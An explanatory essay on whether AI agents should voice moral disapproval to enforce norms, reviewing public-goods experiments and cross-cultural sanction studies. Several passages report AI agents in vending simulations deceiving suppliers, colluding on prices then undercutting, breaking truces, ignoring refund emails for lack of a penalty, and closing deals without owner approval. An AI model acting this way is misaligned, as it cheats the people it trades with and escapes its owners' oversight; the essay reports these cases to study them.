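# Should AI agents express moral disapproval to enforce norms among agents and people?

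## What is expressed moral disapproval, and what is it for?

Expressed moral disapproval means telling someone that their act was wrong, or telling other people so, without taking anything from the person who did it. It is one of the ordinary ways people hold each other to shared rules. AI agents can now do it too. An AI agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal over many steps and can act on its surroundings, for example by sending email or spending money. Agents already write to one another and to strangers on behalf of their users, so somebody has to decide whether they should also object when they come across wrongdoing.

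Suppose an agent that buys supplies for a café asks a wholesaler's agent for forty cases of oat milk. The wholesaler's agent replies that the cases are in the warehouse and takes a deposit. An hour later, the café's agent finds the wholesaler's stock page, which shows that the warehouse ran out a week ago and that the other agent had checked the page before it replied. The café's agent can say nothing and wait, cancel and buy elsewhere, report the seller to the marketplace that hosts them both, or write back that lying about the stock was wrong.

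The case is invented, but it is close to real ones. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment with 69 of the AI company's employees, agents acting for both buyers and sellers made 186 deals for real goods worth just over $4,000 in total, and no agent asked its owner for approval before closing a deal. Agents also lie readily when the goal is profit. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a test in which language models each run a vending machine for a year in simulation. All three models deceived their suppliers: Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments.

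### Disapproval and its neighbours

A norm is a shared expectation in a group about what its members should or should not do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) summarises the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which people follow a norm on condition that they believe others follow it and think it ought to be followed. Brushing one's teeth is a habit rather than a norm in this sense, because people do it whether or not others do. The same entry describes an account by Geoffrey Brennan and colleagues in which accountability is central to norms, so that people may praise and blame each other for following or breaking them.

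On that view disapproval is part of what makes something a norm, and some AI researchers define norms that way. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky et al., 2021) defines social norms as patterns of group behaviour that rest on decentralised approval and disapproval. It treats approval and disapproval as equivalent to reward and punishment, but the difference matters a good deal for whether agents should voice disapproval. Costly punishment takes something of value from the offender and usually leaves the punisher worse off too, whereas a rebuke takes nothing from the offender.

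Indignation, gossip and ostracism are closely related to rebuke. Indignation is disapproval voiced with anger at a wrong, whoever suffered it. (The philosopher P. F. Strawson, as The Open University summarises him for students, used the term more narrowly, for the reaction to a wrong done to somebody else, and called the reaction to a wrong done to oneself resentment.) Gossip is judgement of someone's conduct shared with third parties, usually in that person's absence. Ostracism is the group's refusal to have dealings with the offender. An encyclopedia article, *Norms*, divides sanctions into material ones, such as fines, and symbolic ones, such as expressions of disapproval. Ostracism fits this division badly because it may require only silence, yet can deprive the outcast of a livelihood.

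In the café case, "your stock page shows no oat milk" is a factual correction, which the seller can answer with evidence about its stock. "Cancel the order" is a refusal, which the agent might also send because it found a better price. A message to the marketplace is a report to an authority, which leaves the judgment to someone else. "You knew the shelves were empty and it was wrong to tell me otherwise" is disapproval. By sending it, the agent claims that a norm exists and that the seller's agent was subject to it and broke it, so the message can be wrong in more ways than a correction can. If the stock page was out of date, the rebuke is a false report, meaning an accusation against an agent or person who did not break the norm.

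Agents do mix these responses. Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, describes an earlier vending test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 competed with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a third model, Kimi K3. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, the others agreed, and Sol at once cut its price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. The next day Opus emailed Sol and accused it of manipulation, but said it would not tell head office because Sol's move was competition, not fraud. Opus then matched the $2.14 price, and Sol went to management and demanded that Opus be fined or disqualified.

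The norm in that quarrel was an agreement to overcharge customers. Disapproval can sustain bad norms as well as good ones, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry points to discriminatory norms that persist although they are harmful. The accuser's record was also no better than the target's. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), Opus 5 went back on 11 truces over the whole test, while Sol broke two and Kimi K3 only one. Philosophers would ask whether Opus 5 had standing, meaning the entitlement to blame someone, which a critic can lack even when the criticism is true.

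### The public goods game

Economists study sanctions with the public goods game, an experiment in which each player gains by keeping money and the group gains when all contribute. Four players receive 20 tokens each. All of them decide at the same moment how many tokens to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and shares it equally among the four, whatever each of them put in. A token in the pot therefore returns 0.40 to every player, including the one who gave it. If *c* stands for a player's contribution, that player earns:

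20 − *c* + 0.4 × (the sum of all four contributions)

Masclet, Noussair and colleagues (2003), in *Monetary and Non-Monetary Punishment in the Voluntary Contributions Mechanism*, used these numbers with students in the United States and France. A player who keeps a token gains 0.60, because they have the 1 token but give up a return of 0.40. The other three players lose 0.40 each, or 1.20 together, so the group is 0.60 worse off.

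Now suppose three players put in all their tokens and the fourth puts in none. The pot of 60 tokens grows to 96, and each player receives 24. The three contributors finish with 24 each, while the fourth player, who also kept the original 20, finishes with 44. The fourth player is a free rider, someone who benefits from what the group produces without contributing to it. If the fourth player had also put in everything, all four would have finished with 32, so free riding gave that player 12 more tokens and left each of the others with 8 fewer.

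| Players who give all 20 | Each contributor earns | Each free rider earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – | 128 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| 0 | – | 20 | 80 |

A contributor who stops contributing gains 12 tokens at every step down the table, so the temptation to stop never shrinks. Once two players free ride, the remaining contributors earn 16 tokens each, less than the 20 they started with. Unsurprisingly, contributions in this game usually start at a middling level and decline over the rounds.

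Honest stock listings are roughly this kind of public good. Each seller gains a little by overstating its stock, but every buyer and seller loses when nobody can trust a listing. Unlike the game, the case of the café's deposit has one particular victim with a reason to complain.

### Who pays for enforcement?

Punishment can make free riding less profitable than contributing. Masclet and colleagues used a version of the game from the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter in which players see what the others gave and can then assign them penalty points. Each point removes 10 percent of the target's earnings for the round, and the punisher also pays for the points. Three points would cut the free rider's 44 tokens to 30.8, just below the 32 they would have earned by contributing.

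Suppose, for illustration, that those three points cost one contributor 4 tokens, and that the free rider contributes in full from the next round on. Every contributor then goes from 24 to 32 tokens a round. The punisher has paid 4 tokens to gain 8 a round, but the other two contributors gain the same amount without paying, so each of the three would rather leave the punishing to someone else. A person who follows a norm but leaves its enforcement to others is called a second-order free rider. If all three contributors do this, the original free rider goes unpunished. For players who care only about money, the theory predicts that nobody will punish or contribute in any round. Punishing in the last round can't improve later behaviour, so nobody pays to do it, and without the threat of punishment nobody contributes. The same reasoning then applies to the round before, and so on back to the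 first.

One proposed solution is to punish those who fail to punish. *Cooperation in social dilemmas* describes this idea and suggests an alternative, rewarding people who do enforce. Either way, someone has to take on the burden of the second layer of enforcement, so the same problem may recur one level up.

Some real groups seem to manage it. Mathew (2017), in *How the second-order free rider problem is solved in a small-scale society*, studied the Turkana, herders in northern Kenya whose men go on cattle raids that carry about a 1 percent chance of death. Cowards are criticized and sometimes beaten or fined by men close to their own age. Mathew told Turkana adults stories about a warrior who sees another man's cowardice. They disapproved more of the warrior if he did nothing than if he punished the coward in due measure. They disapproved even more if he punished too harshly or punished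 an innocent man. They were also more likely to think he was wrong if he punished alone, without consulting others. These are reactions to stories, and Mathew heard of no real case of anyone being directly sanctioned for failing to punish. She suggests that subtler consequences may be enough, because joining in a punishment is much less of a burden than joining a raid.

Expressing disapproval seems to avoid this problem, because if enforcement is free, no one saves money by leaving it to others. Masclet and colleagues tested the idea by letting some groups assign points that cost nothing to give, took nothing from the recipient, and only showed how strongly one player disapproved of another's contribution. A player who cares only about money has no reason to contribute more in response to such points, so the theory that predicts no punishment also predicts that disapproval will have no effect.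 Contributions still rose, at first by about as much as under fines, so something must make people respond to disapproval even when it doesn't reduce their earnings.

Outside the laboratory, a rebuke also carries risks for whoever makes it. The café's agent may lose a supplier or draw a complaint in return. When accusations take little effort or risk, false ones are just as easy to make.

### Three accounts of how disapproval could work

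Disapproval may simply tell people what the norm is. A new seller's agent might list an item as "in stock" when it is arriving on Thursday, until enough buyers object. If this is how disapproval works, one clear message can be enough, it needs no threat behind it, and the number of people who agree matters more than how angry they are. Masclet and colleagues found a hint of this. Players who received costless points tended to raise their contributions only when they got more than half of the maximum possible points, which was more than any one critic could assign. The researchers suggest that people may need to see some consensus before they change. *What makes a sanction "stick"?* (2012) offers similar evidence, since cooperation dropped less after verbal sanctions ended than after financial ones did.

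Expressed disapproval may also work as a warning that the critic might contribute less next time, stop trading, or tell everyone else. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* gives language-model agents a gossip system based on this principle. Witnesses broadcast judgements of what they saw in one of five tones, and the more negative tones hint at future ostracism. A warning works only if a penalty could follow later, and it presumably loses its force if none ever does. This account fits well with graduated sanctions, which start mild and grow heavier with repeated or more serious offences.

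A rebuke may also work because it hurts in itself. Masclet and colleagues borrow a distinction between guilt, the discomfort of having harmed others, and shame, the discomfort of having others identify you as the offender. If disapproval works through shame, it should have some effect even between strangers who will not meet again, which is one reason the researchers also ran groups whose members changed every round. This explanation is the hardest to apply to AI agents. Learning a norm or heeding a warning requires only that an agent read messages and adjust to them, but it is an open question whether a rebuke can hurt a language model.

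### Who disapproves of whom

When the café's agent rebukes the wholesaler's agent, one AI agent is expressing disapproval to another. Both act for other people, who may never read the exchange.

If the café's owner tells the agent to invent a rival's quote to push the price down, the agent would be objecting to its own user, who pays for the service and can switch it off. Sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user when the facts or the user's conduct do not warrant it, makes the agent more likely to stay silent. The opposite failure is lecturing people about their own business.

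If a human sales manager wrote the false stock message, the agent's rebuke reaches an outsider who never chose to deal with an AI and may have no way to make it stop. An agent can also send more of these messages than any human could.

People can also express disapproval of agents. In the test that TechRepublic covered, Opus 5 refunded its customers a total of $8.54 over six runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655 and still came out ahead. Opus at one point reasoned that it could save money by ignoring refund emails, since it saw no clear penalty. The customers were simulated, but a real customer who called this shabby would be blaming a machine, and might get further by complaining to the company that runs it.

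### The answers on offer

Some people think agents should express disapproval as members of the group. An agent that profits from an honest market but never objects to a lie is a second-order free rider, and in a market like Project Deal's, no human is watching when the lie happens. But agents could abuse this role. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* reports that misaligned agents, whose aims depart from what people intended, exploit simple enforcement mechanisms for competitive advantage. Sol's complaint against Opus looks like an example, because Sol had been the first to charge the price it complained about. It is also unclear whether agents count as members of the group. Among the Turkana, the right to punish belongs to a particular set of peers, and an AI agent may not be a peer of anyone in the group.

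A more reserved answer is that agents should express moral judgment only when asked. The café's agent would still correct the facts, refuse a bad deal, and tell the owner what it had found. The owner would decide whether to call the wholesaler a liar, which seems right because the owner has to keep dealing with the wholesaler afterwards. But this does little for the wholesaler's next customer, who doesn't know there is anything to ask about.

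The remaining answer is to leave sanctions to institutions such as marketplace operators, employers, regulators and courts, which can check evidence and hear the accused. Agents would only report what they saw. This depends on someone acting on the reports. In the vending test, every email to management got the same automatic reply, that the report "may or may not be acted upon", and management never stepped in. After Project Deal, Anthropic concluded that policy and legal frameworks for AI models that transact on people's behalf do not exist yet.

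## Does disapproval keep people cooperating when no penalty follows?

Where no marketplace or court imposes penalties, an agent that objects to a wrong can only express disapproval. Experiments with people suggest that disapproval alone raises cooperation, but that the effect wears off. It is visible over ten rounds of the public goods game, but it had disappeared by the end of a 40-round experiment.

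### The first ten rounds

Masclet and colleagues split each session into three blocks of ten rounds. Groups played the first and third blocks without sanctions, and the second with either fines or costless disapproval points. In the second block, each player could send every other player between zero and ten points. The computer shuffled the order of the contributions every round so that nobody could target the same person across rounds.

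Groups with fines raised their average contribution from 6.03 tokens out of 20 to 11.14. Groups with disapproval points raised theirs from 6.55 to 8.97. That is about half the increase, but contributions normally fall as this game goes on, so even keeping them level would have been an improvement. The two kinds of group contributed about equally for the first five rounds with sanctions, but by the tenth the groups with fines were contributing more. They did not clearly earn more, because their earnings dropped at first and then only roughly caught up with those of the disapproval groups.

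When the sanctions ended, average contributions fell in all 23 groups. *What makes a sanction "stick"?* reports a more lasting effect from disapproval. In its experiment, 84 students played with fines, with disapproval or with no sanctions, and a fake software crash removed the sanctions after six rounds. Students who had used disapproval still contributed 1.56 euros out of 4 in the last round, compared with 0.79 for those who had used fines and 0.54 for those who had played without sanctions. The researchers think the crash explains the difference from the earlier result, because ending sanctions for no stated reason may suggest that low contributions are now acceptable, while a crash does not. Their groups had also had disapproval from the start, so they never got used to contributing little.

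That result covers only a few rounds and concerns what happens when criticism stops. The harder case is when criticism continues but no penalty follows. *The Role of Emotions in Public Goods Games with and without Punishment* (Noussair, Tucker and colleagues, 2023) found early signs that cooperation declines in that case, using a ten-round version with 92 students in New Zealand. Without sanctions, contributions fell from about 9 tokens to about 3. With fines, they rose from about 11 to between 14 and 15. With disapproval, they started high, began to fall in the third round, and finished between the other two groups, even though students gave out more disapproval points as contributions fell.

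### Forty rounds

Few experiments run long enough to show where that decline ends. A survey of 130 papers on the public goods game found only three studies with more than 30 rounds. Researchers at the University of Guelph, in Canada, had 224 students play 40 rounds in 56 fixed groups of four, with the same 20 tokens and the same 1.6 multiplier as before. The students did not know how many rounds there would be.

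In 16 of the groups, players could spend tokens to punish others, and each token removed 10 percent of the target's earnings for the round. In 14 groups, they could send disapproval points for free. Another 14 groups rated their disapproval in the same way, but no one else saw the ratings. The remaining 12 groups just played the game.

Punishment and disapproval raised contributions by similar amounts at first. Contributions kept rising under punishment, but under disapproval they peaked in round seven and then declined until the groups were contributing no more than those with no sanctions. The table gives the differences in tokens per group, out of a possible 80.

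| Comparison | Rounds 1–7 | Rounds 34–40 | All 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment minus disapproval | 5.2 | 32.9 | 19.9 |
| Punishment minus no sanction | 13.1 | 31.4 | 21.7 |
| Disapproval minus no sanction | 7.8 | −1.5 | 1.8 |

None of the differences in the first column is statistically reliable. The gap of 32.9 tokens, or about 8 per player per round, is reliable, although the plausible range runs from 13.7 to 52.1. The researchers chose seven rounds as the early period because disapproval appeared most effective then, and other cut-offs made little difference to the results.

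As in New Zealand, players criticised more over time, but their criticism had less and less effect. They aimed most of it at low contributors and some at people who had given more than the critic. Researchers call this second pattern antisocial punishment when it involves fines.

The comparison between disapproval and no sanctions is less reliable than the one between disapproval and punishment. Contributions in the groups without sanctions fell at first, as they usually do, but recovered around round 20 for unexplained reasons. If they had kept falling, contributions might have ended up higher with disapproval than without sanctions. Either way, contributions under disapproval were declining.

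Punishment also didn't make people clearly better off. In the first seven rounds, groups with punishment earned 19 tokens a round less than groups with disapproval. In the last seven, they earned 7 more, but that difference could be due to chance. Groups with punishment might have earned more overall if the game had been longer.

Groups whose disapproval stayed private contributed the most in the early rounds, 15.6 tokens per group more than those with public disapproval, and their contributions did not decline over the 40 rounds. They can't have been responding to criticism, because they received none. The researchers concluded that the result was probably a fluke and that others should try to repeat it before relying on it. When they divided these groups by date, only the first seven had contributed unusually much, while the last seven looked like the groups with public disapproval or no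 sanctions. People who can vent their annoyance in private may be less inclined to vent it by contributing less, but that wouldn't explain why these groups were ahead from the first round, before there was anything to be annoyed about.

They are probably right, although splitting the groups after seeing the data, with seven on each side, is a weak test. If chance can shift the results of 14 groups this much, it could also have shifted the results of other groups in the experiment. The main result is more reliable because the gap is twice as large and the early and late groups in the other conditions behaved alike.

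Masclet and colleagues found that the more disapproval points low contributors received, the more they raised their contributions, but offered the causal explanation only as a conjecture. The same pattern appeared in the private groups at Guelph, where people never saw their points, and it was stronger there than among people who did. Someone who gives very little draws a lot of disapproval and also has the most room to give more next time, so the correlation is weak evidence that the criticism made any difference.

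All the participants were students at one Canadian university, with an average age just under 19, and they expressed disapproval as anonymous numbers on a screen. The researchers expect the decline to appear elsewhere, since both people and animals learn to ignore signals that predict nothing. That seems reasonable, but the speed of the decline may differ. The researchers suggest that an angry voice or face may take longer to ignore than a number.

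### Dislike or warning?

If disapproval works because it hurts, it should keep working as long as people dislike it, but if it works as a warning, people should stop responding once they learn that no penalty follows.

The decline at Guelph suggests that disapproval works as a warning, but criticism could also have become less unpleasant with repetition. Groups of strangers offer a better test.

When Masclet and colleagues let players assign each other disapproval points, contributions averaged 4.97 tokens in groups that were reshuffled every round and 8.97 in fixed groups. Peeters and Vorsatz, in *Immaterial rewards and sanctions in a voluntary contribution experiment*, also found that costless sanctions raised contributions only in groups that stayed together, and that increase was not statistically significant.

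Zylbersztejn (2013), in *Strategic signaling or emotional sanctioning*, objected that this comparison is unreliable because playing with strangers changes how much people contribute even when nobody can express disapproval, and the direction of the change varies between experiments. His own design avoids this problem by having players contribute before they know whether they will meet again. He had 96 people in Paris play in pairs. Each player had 15 tokens, and every token contributed returned 0.75 to each of the two. After both had decided what to contribute, the computer announced whether the pair would stay together for another round, with a 50 percent chance either way. The players then sent and read disapproval points, already knowing whether they would play together again.

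Average contributions were 6.9 tokens with disapproval and 3.9 without. In pairs that stayed together, players who had given no more than their partner raised their contributions more when they received more disapproval points. The points had no such effect in pairs that split up. Disapproval also accurately warned that the sender would contribute less. Among players who had given more than their partner and stayed with them, those who sent more disapproval cut their own contributions more. New partners could see how many points a player had received in the previous pair, but did not respond to this information.

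This is good evidence that recipients treated disapproval as a warning, but weaker evidence of what senders meant by it. Senders gave an estimated 0.35 extra points per missing token when the pair was going to continue and 0.33 when it was ending, though Zylbersztejn reports that only the first effect was significant. People seem to have been about as annoyed with a partner they would never meet again.

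Other evidence suggests that the prospect of approval or disapproval can increase cooperation even when no penalty follows. Zylbersztejn cites an experiment by López-Pérez and Vorsatz in which people played a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a game where each of two players does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. Players cooperated more when they knew that a message of approval or disapproval could follow, although there was no later round in which they could lose anything. In the first round of Zylbersztejn's own experiment, contributions were somewhat higher with disapproval (7.7 tokens against 6.4), but with 96 people he could not distinguish this difference from chance.

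Noussair and colleagues looked for the dislike directly by running facial-expression software on video of their players. The more disapproval points players received, the more negative their expressions became, mostly through sadness and disgust rather than anger. But once the researchers accounted for how far each player had been from the group average, the number of points received did not predict any increase in the next contribution. They suspect that people contribute in advance to avoid the unpleasant feeling, but their data can't confirm this. Senders' own expressions improved when they sent points, which may be why people keep criticising long after it has stopped raising contributions.

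Both explanations therefore seem partly true. Disapproval is unpleasant even from a stranger, but in repeated games most of its influence appears to come from what people expect to happen next.

### How much does disapproval have to outweigh?

In the four-player game, a player gains 12 tokens by keeping all 20. If everything is measured in tokens, disapproval can keep that player contributing only if

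sting + (chance of a later loss × size of the loss) > 12

Suppose criticism feels as bad to this player as losing 3 tokens, and the player worries that the other three will refuse to contribute for one round. That would take 60 tokens out of the pot, and the player would lose 0.4 × 60 = 24 tokens. The player will then contribute as long as they think the chance of this happening is above 37.5 percent.

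People come to the game with some experience of disapproval. Suppose two out of three criticisms this player has received have led to a loss. The expected loss is then 16 tokens and the total is 19, so contributing is the better choice. During the game, the others criticise the player for a few small shortfalls but take no further action. Each time, the player has one more experience of criticism that led to no loss.

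| Harmless criticisms so far | Chance of a loss | Expected loss | Sting plus expected loss | Does keeping all 20 pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 in 3 | 16 | 19 | No |
| 1 | 2 in 4 | 12 | 15 | No |
| 2 | 2 in 5 | 9.6 | 12.6 | No |
| 3 | 2 in 6 | 8 | 11 | Yes |
| 7 | 2 in 10 | 4.8 | 7.8 | Yes |

If no loss ever comes, the total falls towards the 3 tokens of sting, a quarter of the 12 that free riding is worth. A player who minds criticism at more than 12 tokens would keep contributing. The figures are illustrative, but the same thing would happen to a wholesaler's agent that received a hundred angry messages about its stock page and never lost an order. The calculation also implies that people will learn to ignore criticism sooner when the temptation is larger, as the Guelph researchers also predict.

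Even without fines, critics in the game can penalize a free rider by no longer contributing. The threat is believable because a critic who stops gains 12 tokens in that round. But one critic acting alone takes only 8 tokens from the free rider. The sting of disapproval brings the total to 11, which is not enough to deter free riding. The critic also takes 8 tokens from each of the two players who did nothing wrong. In a pair, the whole loss falls on the offender, which may be part of the reason warnings worked in Zylbersztejn's experiment.

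A fine targets the free rider more precisely. Three punishment points take 13.2 tokens from a lone free rider's 44. If disapproval stings as much as losing 3 tokens, that fine has to follow about 68 percent of the time to keep the player contributing, compared with 91 percent if disapproval doesn't sting at all. With the same 3-token sting, a fine of all 44 tokens, the most the rules allow, would have to follow only about one time in five. By this calculation, disapproval can reduce how often penalties are needed, but some must still follow.

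### Disapproval backed by penalties

In *Combining monetary and social sanctions to promote cooperation* (2005), Charles Noussair and Steven Tucker found that groups that could use both fines and disapproval contributed more than groups that could use only one, and were better off overall.

One reason may be that fines and criticism convey different messages. Leibbrandt and López-Pérez (2014), in *Different Carrots and Different Sticks*, had students in Madrid respond to another player's choice about how to divide money between them. Those who could express disapproval mostly did so when the choice had harmed them or departed from an equal split. Those who could impose fines were influenced more by whether the other player had ended up richer. Someone fined without explanation may not know whether it was for breaking a rule or for ending up richer.

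*Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) is often cited for the same conclusion. Its experiments used a different game, in which players draw on a shared resource such as a fishery. Each player gains by taking more, but the yield collapses if everyone does. *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1998) gives the results as a percentage of the most each group could have earned.

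| What players could do | Percentage of maximum earnings | After the cost of fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | −3 | – |
| Fine each other | 39 | gains wiped out |
| Talk before every round | 62 | – |
| Talk once, then fine each other | 85 | 69 |

Fines without talk wasted money, and some players who had been fined struck back at whoever they suspected. Talk and fines together did best, but after costs they led repeated talk by only seven points, and results varied a good deal among the groups that talked. The groups with both had just one conversation, before fines became available, so they could agree on a plan but could not criticize anyone for breaking it. Their success therefore supports combining fines with an agreement more than combining fines with criticism.

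The groups that talked before every round were the ones that used criticism, and they did so freely. Players saw only the group's total, so they didn't know who had cheated and had to complain to the whole group. One said that "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon". According to Ostrom, remarks like this were often enough to get the cheat to keep to the agreement again, without a fine.

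That is hard to reconcile with the Guelph result unless the kind of disapproval matters. These players spoke face to face and had made each other a promise. The critic could point to an agreement that the cheat had accepted an hour before, whereas someone who receives a disapproval score on a screen has to guess what the norm is. Similarly, in another public goods experiment, talking face to face or in a chat room raised cooperation more than punishment did, while exchanging only numbers about planned contributions did almost nothing. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) describes a later shared-resource experiment, which Ostrom also worked on, where communication again mattered more than penalties.

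Players broke even their promises more often when the temptation was greater. In an easier version of Ostrom's game, where players had 10 tokens to invest rather than 25, they broke their agreements 5 percent of the time and earned close to the maximum. With 25 tokens, they broke them 13 percent of the time.

The best results came when players set the penalties themselves. Ostrom and her colleagues brought back people who had already played and let six groups decide whether to have fines, and how large. Four groups agreed on a plan and a scale of fines. They earned 93 percent of the maximum and broke their agreements only 4 percent of the time, so they seldom needed the fines. The two groups that did not agree earned 56 percent, with a defection rate of 42 percent. Six groups are very few, and those that agreed may have been more cooperative to begin with.

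## Do societies differ in how they voice disapproval?

Nearly all the experiments described so far took place in North America, western Europe or New Zealand, mostly with students. Research elsewhere suggests that people in very different societies agree that worse behaviour deserves a stronger response. They disagree about what the response should be. In some countries, people think talking about an offender is more appropriate than confronting them, and in some villages, the neighbours leave any demands to the victim's family.

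### Ratings from 57 countries

*Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 22,863 people, about four fifths of them students. Each participant judged ten short scenarios. In one, a character used up a group's shared resource. Four showed people behaving out of place, for example by singing in a library or listening to music on headphones at a funeral. The other five showed people who may have overreacted to someone else, including a man who became violent after someone insulted his mother.

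For each scenario, participants rated the behaviour from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 5 (extremely appropriate). They then rated four responses on the same scale: making an angry remark to the offender, talking to someone else about the offender, avoiding the offender in future, and doing nothing. Earlier research by Catherine Molho and colleagues on direct and indirect punishment in daily life had drawn similar distinctions, but most comparisons between countries had not distinguished between types of sanction.

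Within each country, the researchers measured the correlation, which can range from −1 to 1, between how acceptable people found a behaviour and how acceptable they found each response to it. The less acceptable the behaviour, the more acceptable people found an angry remark about it, with an average correlation of −0.77. The average was −0.67 for gossip and −0.39 for avoidance. Doing nothing was more acceptable when the behaviour was more acceptable, with an average of 0.57. These patterns held in almost every country, so people nearly everywhere seem to recognise angry remarks, gossip and avoidance as ways of expressing disapproval.

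People agreed much less about which response was best. Angry remarks were rated highest in 26 countries and doing nothing in the other 31. Among the alternatives to doing nothing, gossip was rated highest in 17 of those 31 countries and avoidance in Thailand. Even the most popular responses averaged about 2.6 or 2.7 worldwide, barely above the middle of the scale. The offences were mostly minor, and many people evidently thought that singing in a library, for example, didn't warrant a confrontation.

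Countries that rated avoidance as more appropriate tended to rate physical confrontation as more appropriate too (a correlation of 0.56) and gossip as less appropriate (−0.57). This surprised the researchers, because gossip and avoidance both spare the critic a confrontation. Gossip and physical confrontation had a stronger negative correlation (−0.72). Gossip was more acceptable in countries with higher incomes, more gender equality, and more individualistic values, while physical confrontation and avoidance were less acceptable there. Ratings of angry remarks varied less clearly with any of these factors.

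Gossip and the other responses are opposed partly because the researchers adjusted the ratings to give every participant the same overall average, so someone who rated one response highly had to come out lower on others. But the overall pattern stayed much the same after a further adjustment that pushes the ratings of different sanctions up and down together.

Eriksson and colleagues suggest possible reasons for it. People may see avoidance as a punishment because it changes how they treat the offender, and see gossip as a matter between themselves and the listener. Gossip may also be riskier where social circles overlap, because the listener could be a relative or friend of the offender. The survey tested neither idea.

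Ratings like these are weak evidence of how people behave. The researchers recruited whoever was easy to reach, aiming for about 200 students in one major city per country, so the samples include few villagers. In countries where people approved more of a response, they also reported using it more often, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.60, but people who think gossip is shameful may also be less willing to admit to it. The survey also can't show which response makes offenders behave better, and Eriksson and colleagues knew of no evidence from outside the laboratory that compares them.

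### Fines in villages and cities

Experiments with real money show what people do, although the players can usually only take money from each other and cannot speak. Henrich, McElreath and colleagues recruited 1,762 adults from 15 populations for *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (2006), including foragers in Tanzania, hunters and fishers in Siberia, and city dwellers in Ghana.

In one of their games, player 1 decides how to split a day's wage with player 2, who has no say. Suppose the wage is $100. A third player, who has $50 and is not affected by the split, can pay $10 to make player 1 lose $30. The players are anonymous and play only once, so the third player gains nothing by paying.

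In every population, more third players paid to punish when player 1 gave less. Overall, about two thirds of them were willing to punish someone who gave nothing. The share was around 28 percent among the Hadza of Tanzania and the Tsimane of Bolivia, and over 90 percent among the Gusii and the Maragoli, two farming peoples in Kenya. Age, sex, schooling, income and wealth left a large part of this variation unexplained. Populations that punished more were also more generous in a separate game without punishment. That fits the theory that punishment and generosity develop together, but a correlation across so few populations cannot show which came first.

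Some people punished generosity. In another game, player 2 could refuse player 1's offer, leaving both with nothing. In six of the 14 non-student populations, some people refused offers of more than half, and they refused more often as the offers grew. In two populations, at least half refused an offer of the entire sum. Henrich and colleagues argue that these players understood the rules.

Hostility to generous people can do real damage when a group plays repeatedly. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008), 1,120 students in 16 cities played the public goods game in fixed groups of four. They had the same 20 tokens and the same return on each token as in the earlier experiments, and played ten rounds without fines and ten with them. Punishers paid one token for every three they took from a target, who never learned who had imposed the fine.

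Students in different cities punished low contributors to a broadly similar degree. They differed far more in antisocial punishment, which means fining people who had given as much as the punisher or more. This was rare in some cities, while in others students fined high contributors as harshly as low contributors. The table gives average contributions out of 20 tokens for six of the cities, starting with the one where antisocial punishment was rarest.

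| City | Contribution without fines | Contribution with fines | Rank for antisocial punishment (1 = most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | 16 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 | 15 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 | 9 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 | 6 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | 2 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | 1 |

Fines raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities and made no reliable difference in the other five. Students in Melbourne were the least cooperative without fines and gained the most from them, while students in Muscat started out twice as cooperative and gained nothing. Contributions tended to be lower in cities with more antisocial punishment, with a correlation of −0.90 across the 16 cities.

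Revenge seems to explain some of this. Players who had just been fined gave out more antisocial punishment in the next round. They did not know who had fined them, but would naturally suspect the high contributors. Herrmann and colleagues also suggest that some players resented people who made them look bad, and that others wanted to push a good contributor to give even more. Free riders' responses to fines also varied by city, which the researchers think may reflect how ashamed the fines made them feel.

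Antisocial punishment was heavier in countries where people trusted the police and courts less, and where they were more forgiving of tax evasion and fare dodging. This is a problem for relying on peers to enforce norms where institutions are missing, as they are in most markets for AI agents. If weak institutions cause people to punish the wrong targets, peer enforcement will work worst where people need it most. But the evidence is a correlation across 16 cities, with about 70 students in each. It also concerns fines, and people may not misdirect verbal disapproval in the same places or to the same extent.

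### Public criticism in Zimbabwe

Criticism can also be misdirected. *Social dilemmas and shame-based sanctions* (Barr, 2001) reports on a public goods game in 18 rural communities in Zimbabwe, where people could comment on their neighbours' contributions. *Do Men Really have no Shame?* (Barr and Kinsey, 2002) describes how such sessions worked with 308 people in 12 villages.

The villagers sat outdoors, about two metres apart, each with 100 Zimbabwean dollars, then worth about two US dollars. Each belonged to a group of five but didn't know which neighbours were in it. They played two games anonymously. In the third, they had to announce their contributions to everyone present. A research assistant then stood beside each player in turn, named the player and the sum, and asked whether anyone had anything to say about it. Other assistants recorded who criticised whom. Everyone then played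 one more public game.

Barr found that cooperation rose in 14 of the 18 communities when people could impose sanctions. In 13 communities, they used this chance to criticise one another, mostly in a lighthearted way. People criticised both low and high contributors. Players who had given little and heard others criticised for giving the same amount gave more the next time. Those who were criticised themselves raised their contributions by significantly less. Players who had given a lot and heard others criticised for doing so gave less afterwards.

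These results best fit the view that people learn what the norm is from disapproval. A low contributor who overhears a neighbour being teased can learn the norm without being embarrassed. Cooperation also fell where people could have criticised but didn't, perhaps because everyone took the silence to mean that low contributions were fine.

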